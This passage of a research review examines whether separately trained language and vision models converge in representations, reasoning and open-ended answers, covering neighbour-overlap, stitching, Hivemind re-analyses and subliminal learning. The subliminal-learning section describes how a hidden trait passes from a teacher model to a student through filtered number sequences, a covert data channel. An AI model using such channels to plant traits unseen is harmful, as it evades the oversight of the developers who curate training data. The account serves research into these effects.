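They argue that 1,024 pictures cover very little of the world's variety. Suppose the set contains a photograph of a Volkswagen Beetle seen from the side, and only one other car. The vision model and the language model will probably both choose the other car as the Beetle's nearest neighbour, because nothing else in the set is as similar. If the set contained thousands of cars, the vision model might choose another car seen from the side, while the language model might choose a caption about another Beetle. Both choices would be reasonable, but the models would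 no longer agree.

To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original pictures as queries but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections of a million pictures from Wikipedia and then 15 million from the web. They first removed duplicate pictures and captions. They mainly compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

With k = 10, the neighbour overlap fell from 0.135 for 1,024 pictures to 0.008 for 15 million. On average, a picture and its caption shared more than one of their ten nearest neighbours in the small set, but only about one for every 12 pictures in the largest. With k = 1, the overlap fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the remaining matches that Koepke and colleagues inspected in the larger sets were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

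An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, which is below one in a million for a set of this size, so the two models' arrangements are clearly related. But Koepke and colleagues argue that identical arrangements would agree at every level of detail, and these agree only at a coarse one. When they enlarged the set and kept k, the number of neighbours compared, at 1% of the total, the overlap stayed about the same. In a set of 15 million, k is then 150,000, which is more like comparing broad categories than close matches.

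They interpret the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction the same way. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so a list of ten in the small set is as coarse as a list of 150,000 in the large one. On this reading, the models agree on roughly what kind of thing a picture shows, and a small dataset makes that look like agreement about close neighbours. Similarly, with a million pictures, overlap no longer rose with language ability at k = 10, but it did when k was 1% of the set.

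Shi and colleagues object that the collapse is at least partly an effect of the set's size. If k stays fixed while the set grows, each neighbourhood shrinks, so the test gets harder. Koepke and colleagues accept this, but to see whether any two models would fail the harder test, they also ran it on pairs of language models and pairs of vision models. Those overlaps fell by half at most, while the overlap between text and images at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold. The larger drop therefore reflects a real difference between text and image models, although its size depends on the size of the set.

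Poor captions don't explain the drop either. Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write descriptions averaging nearly 500 words for a million of the pictures. The richer text raised the overlap, but the overlap still fell as the set grew. The result also held for several other language and vision models, and when the researchers chose the best layers separately for each set size.

Some of the disagreement may still come from the way researchers pair the data. Pictures and captions can each have many good matches, but the original test gave each picture exactly one caption. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of pictures per caption from one to 12, neighbour overlap dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, but CKA and RSA barely changed. They treat this drop as a flaw in the measure. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently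 they represent different captions of the same scene, and that this consistency changes with model size. A raw score therefore reflects both this consistency and the similarity between text and images. Correcting for the consistency changed the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with size in two datasets.

Koepke and colleagues then looked for the level of detail at which agreement ends, using long descriptions of pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They reduced each model's representations to the few directions along which those representations varied most. The RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Each model ordered the pictures consistently along the directions with less variation, so those directions were not noise, but the two models ordered the pictures differently.

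In some of the paper's results, agreement does not fade as the detail gets finer. Across all the ImageNet pictures, the RSA between language and vision models was 51–58% of the RSA between two vision models. Within single classes, such as pictures of one breed of dog, the figure was 77–85%. It may be higher there because vision models agree less with each other within a class, which would lower the baseline. Even so, "coarse agreement, fine disagreement" describes the enlarged neighbour test better than it describes the paper's results as a whole.

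### Newer language models and the old trend

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better language models still resemble vision models more closely. They used the original 1,024 pictures and 55 language models: 19 from the original study and 36 additions, most of them newer, such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They fitted a line relating the 19 original models' benchmark scores to their neighbour overlap with DINOv2, then used it to predict the overlaps of the other 36.

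R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 if the line does no better than assuming the average for every model, and negative if it does worse. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. The newer models scored higher on the benchmarks, but their overlap with DINOv2 had levelled off. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued.

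Post-training doesn't seem to be the cause, because newer base models levelled off as well. The choice of benchmark probably matters. A model can get much better at school mathematics without representing picture captions differently, so improvement in mathematics is a poor reason to expect greater similarity to a vision model. The vision model may also limit the similarity. Koepke and colleagues found the same plateau with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they did not test newer language models against a range of newer vision models. Their result shows that the original trend line fails for recent language models, but not whether similarity would rise again if both kinds of model improved.

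### Which items are related and how far apart they are

You et al. accept Gröger et al.'s correction for chance but dispute their conclusion from it. Neighbour overlap is local and compares only relations, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. When only one trend survives the correction, either difference could explain why. You et al. separate these explanations by building a global measure that ignores distances.

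Their measure uses the shortest network that connects all the items, like the shortest set of roads that joins every town. For n items, this network has n − 1 links. The researchers build one network for each model and calculate the share of links that the two have in common. In the earlier example of five animals, model A's network links the wolf to the dog, the fox and the coyote, and links the fox to the jellyfish. Model B's network differs only in linking the jellyfish to the coyote instead of to the fox. The networks share three of four links, so the score is 0.75. If the animals were shuffled at random, the expected score would be 2/n, or 0.4.

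You et al. applied this measure to the same 204 pairs of language and vision models. All pairs scored above chance after the correction, and larger models generally scored higher. The pairs ranked in almost the same order as they did under neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

They then added distances to the comparison. A shared link or neighbour now counts fully only if its length is the same in both models, after adjusting for the overall scale of each space. A setting called τ, unrelated to the threshold τ above, controls how strict this is. If a link's length differs by 10% between the two models, the link counts as 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

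At τ = 1, the average score was 86% of its original value for neighbours and 83% for the network. At τ = 0.1, it was 39% and 35%, and at τ = 0.01 it was below 6% for both. Some loss is inevitable, because a stricter rule can only lower a score. The trend with model size also weakened, which is more informative because reducing every score by the same proportion would not have changed the ranking of models. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and neighbour score fell from 0.91 without distances to 0.38 at τ = 0.1. For the network, it fell from 0.77 to 0.39.

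The two papers agree that distances converge much less than relations do. But Gröger et al. conclude that convergence is only local, while You et al. find it in the global network as well and attribute the missing trend in CKA to its use of numerical similarities.

The network is less global than its name suggests. It always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. This may explain why its scores track neighbour overlap so closely. You et al. acknowledge that individual links need not be long, but call the measure global because the links together connect the whole set.

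Better evidence for their view comes from Koepke and colleagues' results for RSA, which uses the rank order of all the distances. Among the 19 original language models, performance on the two text-prediction benchmarks still explained 60% and 69% of the variation in RSA with DINOv2 after the correction for chance, compared with 21% and 32% for CKA. A global measure can therefore keep much of its trend if it compares the order of distances and ignores their exact size, which counts against the claim that convergence is only local. The newer models did not continue the trend in RSA either.

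The objection about sparse data also applies to the study by You and colleagues, which used the same 1,024 pictures and so can't show whether the shared links would survive in a set of millions. The study also didn't compare language models with each other, so it doesn't show how much of the score is lost between two models trained on the same kind of data when distances have to match.

### What survives for models from different labs

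The criticism applies mainly to comparisons between text and images. The same tests found much stronger agreement between language models, which are mostly what someone choosing between several labs' assistants is comparing. However, the figures need careful interpretation because few of them come from models trained by different labs.

| Models compared | Measure | Score | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
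| OpenLLaMA, 3 and 13 billion weights | Neighbour overlap, k = 1, sets of up to a million | 0.59–0.62 | Same family |
| DINOv2, base and giant | Neighbour overlap, k = 1, sets of up to a million | 0.35–0.45 | Same family |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | RSA on ImageNet pictures | About 0.82 | Two generations, both from Meta |
| Six language models | RSA within ImageNet classes, using captions | 0.94–0.98 | Several unnamed families |

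All of these figures come from Koepke and colleagues. The overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the enlarged sets show that neighbour overlap doesn't have to collapse as a set grows. They provide little evidence about convergence between different labs' models, because each pair consists of a smaller and a larger version of the same model. The closest thing to a cross-lab test on these sets compared DINOv2 with CLIP, two vision models from different organisations with different training methods. Their overlap was lower than that of the same-family pairs, but it fell far less than the overlap between text and images as the sets grew. No pair of language models from different families was tested on the enlarged sets.

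The six language models are more relevant. They came from different families and agreed almost perfectly on which descriptions within a class were more alike. If this result is typical, separately trained language models agree on fine distinctions as well as broad categories, at least when they read the same long descriptions.

The high similarity between language models may not be typical. Two descriptions of a white poodle on a sofa share many words, so a program that only counted words would also rate them as similar. Shuffling the captions can't show whether the similarity goes deeper than shared words, because it removes the effect of those words along with everything else. The scores also vary with the text. With the short original captions from Wikipedia, the RSA between two language models from different families was only 0.75, compared with 0.92 or more among the language models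 that Koepke and colleagues tested on the longer Gemini descriptions. They attribute the difference to noise in the captions. Another possibility is that models differ more when the text leaves more for them to fill in, which is also when a user would most want a second opinion.

Jha and colleagues' translator also suggests that text models share fine detail, but it worked on embedding models, which are trained with a different objective from language models.

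The debate continues. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original hypothesis, for discussing their disagreements openly, and Shi and colleagues' reply came out in October 2026. The most useful next experiment for comparing labs would be to run a million varied passages through base models from several labs and compare their nearest neighbours with those of two training runs of a single model. That would show how much a change of lab alters a model's representations beyond the effect of a new random seed.

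## Whether models that are alike inside also reason and behave alike

Two labs' language models may reason differently even if they represent text almost identically, because the effect of a representation depends on the layers that follow.

### The same behaviour from different arrangements

Suppose a small network stores each animal's number of legs and a danger rating from 0 to 1. The wolf is at (4, 0.9), the dog at (4, 0.1) and the jellyfish at (0, 1), so the wolf's nearest neighbour is the dog. A second network is identical except that it multiplies the danger rating by 10, and its next layer divides it by 10 again. The two networks always give the same output, but in the second one the wolf is at (4, 9), the dog at (4, 1) and the jellyfish at (0, 10). The wolf's nearest neighbour is now the jellyfish, about 4 units away, while the dog is 8 units away.

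Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, which are simple enough to give exact formulas for every set of weights that achieves the lowest possible error on a task. Many of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the representations between the two layers. For a task of placing items in a hierarchy, they chose a perfect solution in which the items' representations formed the shape of an elephant. They then altered a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits until its representations of 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answers on the training images.

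Two networks can also have similar internal representations but compute different functions, because they can share a middle layer and differ only in the last one. When Braun and colleagues let the weights drift at random among the less constrained solutions, the similarity between networks, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

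If a network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, or with the weights whose performance suffers least from small random errors in them, the training data fix its whole table of similarities between inputs. Requiring accuracy on new data or tolerance of noisy inputs does not fix these similarities. This gives some support to Huh and colleagues' argument from simplicity, since developers often penalise large weights during training. When two networks do arrange inputs alike, the cause may therefore be a shared tendency towards solutions of these two kinds, because the task alone doesn't require the similarity.

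The proof shows what is possible in very simple networks, and training may rarely produce such cases. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) supports a link between geometry and function. It shows that when researchers join two networks, the match between their similarity tables sets an upper limit on the error of the combined network. Similar geometry therefore has some bearing on whether one network can use another's representations, and researchers can also test this directly.

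### Joining one network to another

Researchers use model stitching to test whether networks that are alike inside also behave alike, and Huh and colleagues cite it as evidence of convergence. Researchers freeze two trained networks and train only a simple map from the output of network B's first layers to the input of network A's remaining layers. The stitching penalty is the hybrid's error minus A's error. If A gets 5% of pictures wrong and the hybrid gets 7% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points. The map is usually linear, and it has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the task itself and hide any mismatch between the networks.

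In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined parts of two image networks and showed that some early layers were interchangeable. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) found that this method, called stitching, works much more widely. When two image classifiers differed only in their random starting weights, they could be joined at any layer with at most 3 points of extra error. Joining a network trained with labelled pictures to one trained without them added at most 5 points. In one such comparison, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, yet the extra error never exceeded 3 points, so a low CKA can also mislead. As a check, the researchers stitched in an untrained network, which added a lot of error, especially at later layers.

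Bansal and colleagues also trained a network only to tell animals from objects. The first half of its layers worked as well inside a ten-class network as that network's own layers did. The choice of task made more difference in the later layers. This suggests that separately trained networks have more in common in their general-purpose early processing than in the later steps that produce an answer.

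A successful stitch still doesn't show that two networks reason alike. Suppose one network recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. On photographs of cows in fields, a linear map can convert the signal for "cow-shaped" into the signal for "grassy", and the hybrid will work. The difference would show only on an unusual picture, such as a cow on a beach. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes successful stitches between real networks trained to rely on different visual cues. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) explains that the map can succeed by producing only a few representations that trigger the right outputs, without reproducing the variety the receiving network normally forms.

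Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found another reason to doubt that high accuracy after stitching shows two networks are alike inside. In small image networks, they could use a map to feed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. The two layers should be doing different work, so the map probably produced some other input that happened to give good results.

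A stitched model that performs well can even be evidence that the two original models differ. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large vision models with different training data and objectives can be stitched reliably if the map between them is trained appropriately, and that the stitched models consistently beat the baselines. It attributes this improvement to the original models' complementary knowledge.

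### Stitching language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025) joined small and large models from the same family, mostly at middle layers. The hybrids could still predict text, but their prediction loss was 8% to 39% higher than the loss of the model that supplied the later layers. The models in each pair had learned from the same data, so conditions were favourable for joining them.

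In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) combined models from different labs. They took the final state of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, converted it with a linear map, and used the output step of Meta's Llama-3-8B to select the next token. On 100 multiple-choice questions, this hybrid scored 70%, the same as Qwen alone, while Llama alone scored 58%. The reverse hybrid, which used Llama's states and Qwen's output step, scored 58%. Each hybrid was therefore about as accurate as the model that produced its states.

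The method also worked only at the end of the network. Accuracy was 0% with states taken from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. The researchers conclude that the models share an output format and that this is not evidence of shared reasoning. The 0% results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the hybrid seems to have sent the converted states straight to the output step without running the receiving model's remaining layers. That step is built for final-layer states, so even a model's own middle-layer states might produce nonsense there. The method also depended heavily on whether the two models split text into tokens in the same way, which has little to do with how they reason.

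Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, converted internal states from Pythia-160M, a small open model, inserted them about two-thirds of the way through the larger Pythia-410M, and ran the remaining layers. They used questions that required combining several facts. The converted states closely matched the larger model's own, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

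| State used in the larger model | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Its own | 8.8% |
| Its own, plus a little of the converted state | 9.3% |
| The converted state alone | 0.3% |
| The converted state, enlarged to the normal length | 0.8% |

The small gain in the second row is within the range of chance. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees, which leaves an error almost a quarter as long as the vector. The lost part may contain information the later layers need, just as BERT's smallest directions of variation mattered for judging film reviews. The experiment covers only one pair of models, and the larger one could barely do the task to begin with. Still, it is a clear case where two sets of representations matched well by a standard measure, but one could not replace the other.

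### Sixteen models on 800 problems

*Convergence Without Understanding*, by Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang, is the most direct attempt to separate shared representations from shared reasoning. They gave 800 problems on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense to 16 language models from eight families. They recorded each model's state at every layer at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything.

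Usama and Chang then looked for a "decision" layer in each model, the first layer whose state let a simple classifier predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Among the 14 smaller models, the average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before the decision layer and 0.274 in the layers after it. CKA fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that models encode a question in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer.

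They also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). They attribute this to models spreading their attention over the whole question when a problem is hard, which blurs the differences between models. The pattern was clear in science and misconceptions and negligible in common sense. It reversed in mathematics (0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones), perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation.

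These results fit the idea that similar representations can accompany different reasoning, but they have serious weaknesses:

- The models are mostly small. Fourteen have between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, and the other two, with about 70 billion, took part only in a check of the result on hard and easy problems.
- The paper doesn't correct CKA for chance. By the earlier formula, random values in a layer as wide as Qwen2.5-7B's would score about 0.95 on the 201 hard problems. Real layers have lower chance scores, but nobody can say how much of the 0.897 is real. Neighbour overlap, which avoids this bias, was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584), so the difference itself is more believable than the scores.
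- Untrained networks had a higher CKA than trained ones, as mentioned earlier, and neighbour overlap gave the same order. An untrained network may do little more than register which words two questions share, so a high score need not reflect anything a model has learned.
- A separate analysis in the paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for "deep" layers, which is hard to square with 0.274 after the decision.

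Usama and Chang also tested whether models represent the correctness of their own answers in similar ways. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's internal states whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions it relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. Usama and Chang take this to mean that the models share the information but don't use it. But the classifier was only about three points better than guessing, so the result may equally mean that they had found very little shared information to delete.

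The drop in CKA after the decision layer also seems to conflict with the stitching result for Qwen and Llama, in which only the last layers were compatible. But the linear map used in stitching can shrink or discard whatever the output step doesn't need, while CKA includes all of it and gives the most weight to the largest directions of variation. Two models' late layers can therefore contain compatible predictions even when their representations are very different overall.

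### What copies share that other models mostly don't

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, provides a different kind of evidence. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing anything that referred to the trait, they trained a "student" copy of the same original model on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student tended to choose owls. If the student came from a different base model, the preference generally didn't transfer.

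*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the effect within single models and offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal states. The vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way that depends on that model's particular weights. A copy has the same weights, so the easiest way for it to imitate the numbers is to learn the same vector, and a love of cats comes with it. In a different model, the vector for cats affects numbers differently. Adding the cat vector and others like it helped models predict number sequences from a copy with the same trait, but adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen, another developer's model.

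Later experiments show that traits can pass between model families through training data, but much less readily than within a family. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen was told to love cats and then generated a million number sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding to a skill. Training on answers to unrelated requests from a Qwen teacher that was very good at counting letters raised another Qwen model's letter-counting accuracy from about 27% to as much as 60%. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

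Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student models had in common. They used small base models and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
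| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer doesn't require a shared base model, but it is far weaker without one. Most of the loss appeared even between two Pythia models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data, so for transfer, a second training run by the same lab is much more like a different model than a copy.

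The training method also matters. When students learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Those lists include the probabilities of animal names, so much of the signal no longer depends on a model's particular weights. Several studies cited by Tang and colleagues report that preferences can also pass between model families through ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a small model's weights.

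Subliminal learning shows that copies of a model share detailed internal associations that separately trained models mostly do not share, even when the usual similarity scores between those models are high. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning, because a link between cats and certain numbers has no effect on how a model plans a clinical trial. Two models could differ in thousands of such links and still recommend the same trial.

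### What a representation is about

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren raise a further, philosophical objection: matching geometry, even if measured perfectly, cannot settle what a representation is about. They draw on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state occurs in someone's brain whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the person mistook the horse for one. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or horse in poor light", and the person made no mistake.

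Similarity measures have the same problem because they depend only on which inputs produce which states. If every cow in the test pictures stands on grass, a network that detects cows and one that detects grass can have identical arrangements of states, so no similarity score will distinguish them. More varied pictures would separate these two networks, but some other feature will always accompany cows in the new set.

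One family of theories holds that a state is about whatever its function is to track. In the classic version, these functions come from evolution, so the states of language models would have no content. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which functions can also come from learning. A state's content then depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, so researchers would have to trace what the later layers do with a representation and how it contributes to success or failure.

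The objection is strongest against the claim that models are converging on reality itself. It matters less to someone choosing between several labs' assistants, who can compare their answers directly without knowing what the internal states represent.

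## Similar answers to open-ended questions

Researchers can compare models' answers without looking inside the models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *Artificial Hivemind* and concluded that language models repeat both themselves and one another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that conclusion in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using new answers and many of the original ones. They agree that the answers are alike, but argue that the original measurements overstate the similarity and misrepresent its pattern.

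### A hundred prompts, fifty answers each

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. They selected 37,426 short English requests and had GPT-4o separate those with one right answer from those with many. This left 26,070 open-ended prompts. About 58% asked for creative content, and 15% asked for ideas.

For the main experiment, the researchers sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 prompts that people had confirmed were open-ended. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in the main text. Those 25 produced 125,000 answers.

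Jiang and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and top-p to 0.9, which means the software draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it never draws the third. They describe these settings as highly random, but top-p removes some variety by excluding the least likely tokens at every step.

### Turning answers into a similarity score

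An embedding model from OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small, converted each answer into a single vector. Because the same embedding model produced every vector, researchers can directly compare the vectors of answers written by different models. The vectors describe only the finished text, so they provide no information about the internal representations of the models that wrote it.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

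cos(a, b) = Σ a(i) b(i) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. Suppose one answer has the vector (3, 4) and another has (4, 3). Their dot product is 24 and both have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. An answer with the vector (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0 to the first one.

A model's within-model similarity for a prompt is the average similarity over all 1,225 pairs of its 50 answers. Between-model similarity is the average over pairs with one answer from each model.

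Embedding similarity depends on subject, wording and format as well as ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two examples from a task about fitness. Two people suggested eating more fruit in different words, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A language model proposed a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which had a similarity of 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

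### High scores within and between models

Jiang and colleagues found that average within-model similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of model-prompt combinations and 0.9 in 44%. They also tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one, and raised the temperature to 2. The scores fell, but they report that 81% of pairs still exceeded 0.7 and 61% exceeded 0.8.

Similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.82 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 to GPT-4o, although a different company built each model.

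Some answers also shared exact phrases. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". The prompt included the word "iPhone", but not "elevate" or "without compromising". Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Because both models came from the same lab, this example provides little evidence about models from different labs.

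Jiang and colleagues then pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each prompt and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, which they take as a sign that models are hard to tell apart.

They also collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. Automated scores, including those of the reward models that developers use in post-training, matched the human averages less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Some of this drop is inevitable, because correlations tend to fall when scores vary less. But if reward models do score one of several equally good answers higher, training on those scores could make answers more uniform.

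### One river and a long tail

In one example, Jiang and colleagues reduced the vectors for answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" to two dimensions and plotted them. They reported two clusters, one of answers comparing time to a river and the other of answers comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, collecting 750 answers. The two-dimensional plot of such answers preserves only 25% to 41% of the variation in the vectors, depending on the topic and the embedding model, so it can make separate groups look like one. Three clustering methods applied in many more dimensions all produced more than two clusters.

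Clusters of vectors don't necessarily correspond to ideas, so the researchers also had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, label what each answer compared time to. They did the same with 2,150 answers from 43 open-weight models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. To check the labels, they had the model label 100 answers from each set again in a separate run, without the first labels. The two runs gave the same main image for all 100 of the new answers and 96 of those from Jiang and colleagues.

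| What time is compared to | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. In both sets, one image dominates and many others are rare. The weaver, supposedly the centre of the second cluster, appears in only 3.3% of the original answers.

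This corrects the description of the pattern but doesn't make the answers more varied. Many of the rare images came from five models that tended to list several metaphors. Among the 617 new answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river and 5.2% used the next most common image. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise such distributions by an effective number of images, the exponential of −Σ p log p, where p is each image's share. The single-metaphor answers gave 1.86, which makes them slightly more concentrated than two equally common images, which would give 2.

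Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the shape of the distribution still matters for finding a remedy. Rarer metaphors already appear under an ordinary prompt, so a better prompt might bring out more of them without changing the models.

Answers about time were also unusually uniform. For 12 topics, Claude Fable 5 assigned each of 100 answers to one core idea, and the researchers repeated this with a second sample. The table gives the averages for seven of the topics.

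| Topic of the metaphor | Share of answers with the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 72% | 1.6 |
| Time | 68% | 1.6 |
| The Internet | 63% | 2.4 |
| Love | 41% | 3.3 |
| Friendship | 36% | 2.8 |
| Hope | 24% | 4.4 |
| Nature | 23% | 4.9 |

(The share for time is lower than the river's 80.5% because this test counted ideas instead of images and allowed only one per answer.)

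Two answers about time drawn at random from the pool would both express the most common idea in 46% of cases, compared with 5% for answers about nature. The effective numbers probably understate the variety, because they leave out any idea that appeared fewer than ten times in a sample. About 20% of all answers expressed none of the counted ideas.

The result for time is therefore real, but it is weak evidence of how uniform answers are in general. Also, all 12 prompts asked for metaphors, which are a small part of what people request from a chatbot.

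### A harder baseline for similarity

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a null baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to different prompts had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, and Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of about 0.11 for such pairs. But in one of those pairs, one answer might introduce an invented religion while the other describes what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more alike than that, whoever wrote them.

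The re-analysis therefore uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues picked these pairs from the original answers of the 43 open-weight models in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers' vectors into clusters and paired answers from different clusters. This method is somewhat circular, because the same vectors determine both the clusters and the similarity scores. For 15 prompts, they instead had Claude Fable 5 sort 100 answers by idea from the text alone.

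| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 20% |

Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same prompt, which gives two answers the same subject and often the same format. The different-idea pairs may also include a writing style that all the models share, which would raise the baseline and hide some of the similarity between models. Only a comparison with human writing could reveal this, and the original study had no human answers to the same prompts. The river is an ancient human metaphor for time, so models' frequent use of it doesn't by itself show that they are less varied than people.

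Some excess similarity remains after the stricter comparison. In the original study's min-p test, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, 1.9 times the share for pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times the share for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it appears against the original baseline.

That ratio is rough. The 61% appears to be a share of averages, one for each model and prompt, as in the main experiment, whereas the 32% and 20% are shares of individual pairs. The 61% also describes answers from the same model, while nearly all the different-idea pairs join different models, because they come from a pool of 43. The excess may therefore come largely from models repeating themselves rather than from similarity between different labs' models.

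Answers from different models have an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while the median for pairs of answers that express different ideas is 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest-scoring pairs of models are barely above that median, and the highest are about 0.1 above it. The two sets of figures cover different models and only partly the same prompts, so they can't give a precise estimate of how often two labs' models express the same idea. But they show that two models can have an average similarity of 0.75 even if many of their pairs of answers express different ideas.

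A single threshold is also not equally strict for every prompt, because the typical similarity of different-idea pairs ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across the 15 labelled prompts. Even within one prompt, cosine similarity only weakly indicates whether two answers share an idea. A same-idea pair picked at random scores higher than a different-idea pair picked at random about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

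The finding about the 50 most similar answers also lacks a suitable baseline. All 50 could come from one model if every model had its own separate kind of answer. If the models were indistinguishable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models, because each model would have a 12.5% chance of contributing none. The observed figure of eight models is closer to one than to 22. The 50 most similar answers are not a random draw, so 22 is only a guide, but eight is not strong evidence that models are interchangeable.

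### Whether a different prompt helps

Jiang and colleagues argued that developers would have to change how they train models, because min-p sampling had failed to remove the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out others, and they cite an earlier reanalysis of human ratings that found no evidence that min-p increases diversity. Jiang and colleagues also hadn't tested any change to training.

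Schaeffer and colleagues then tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on their 15 models. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling images, and in another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and do something else. The rewordings made each model's answers more varied on all three embedding measures.

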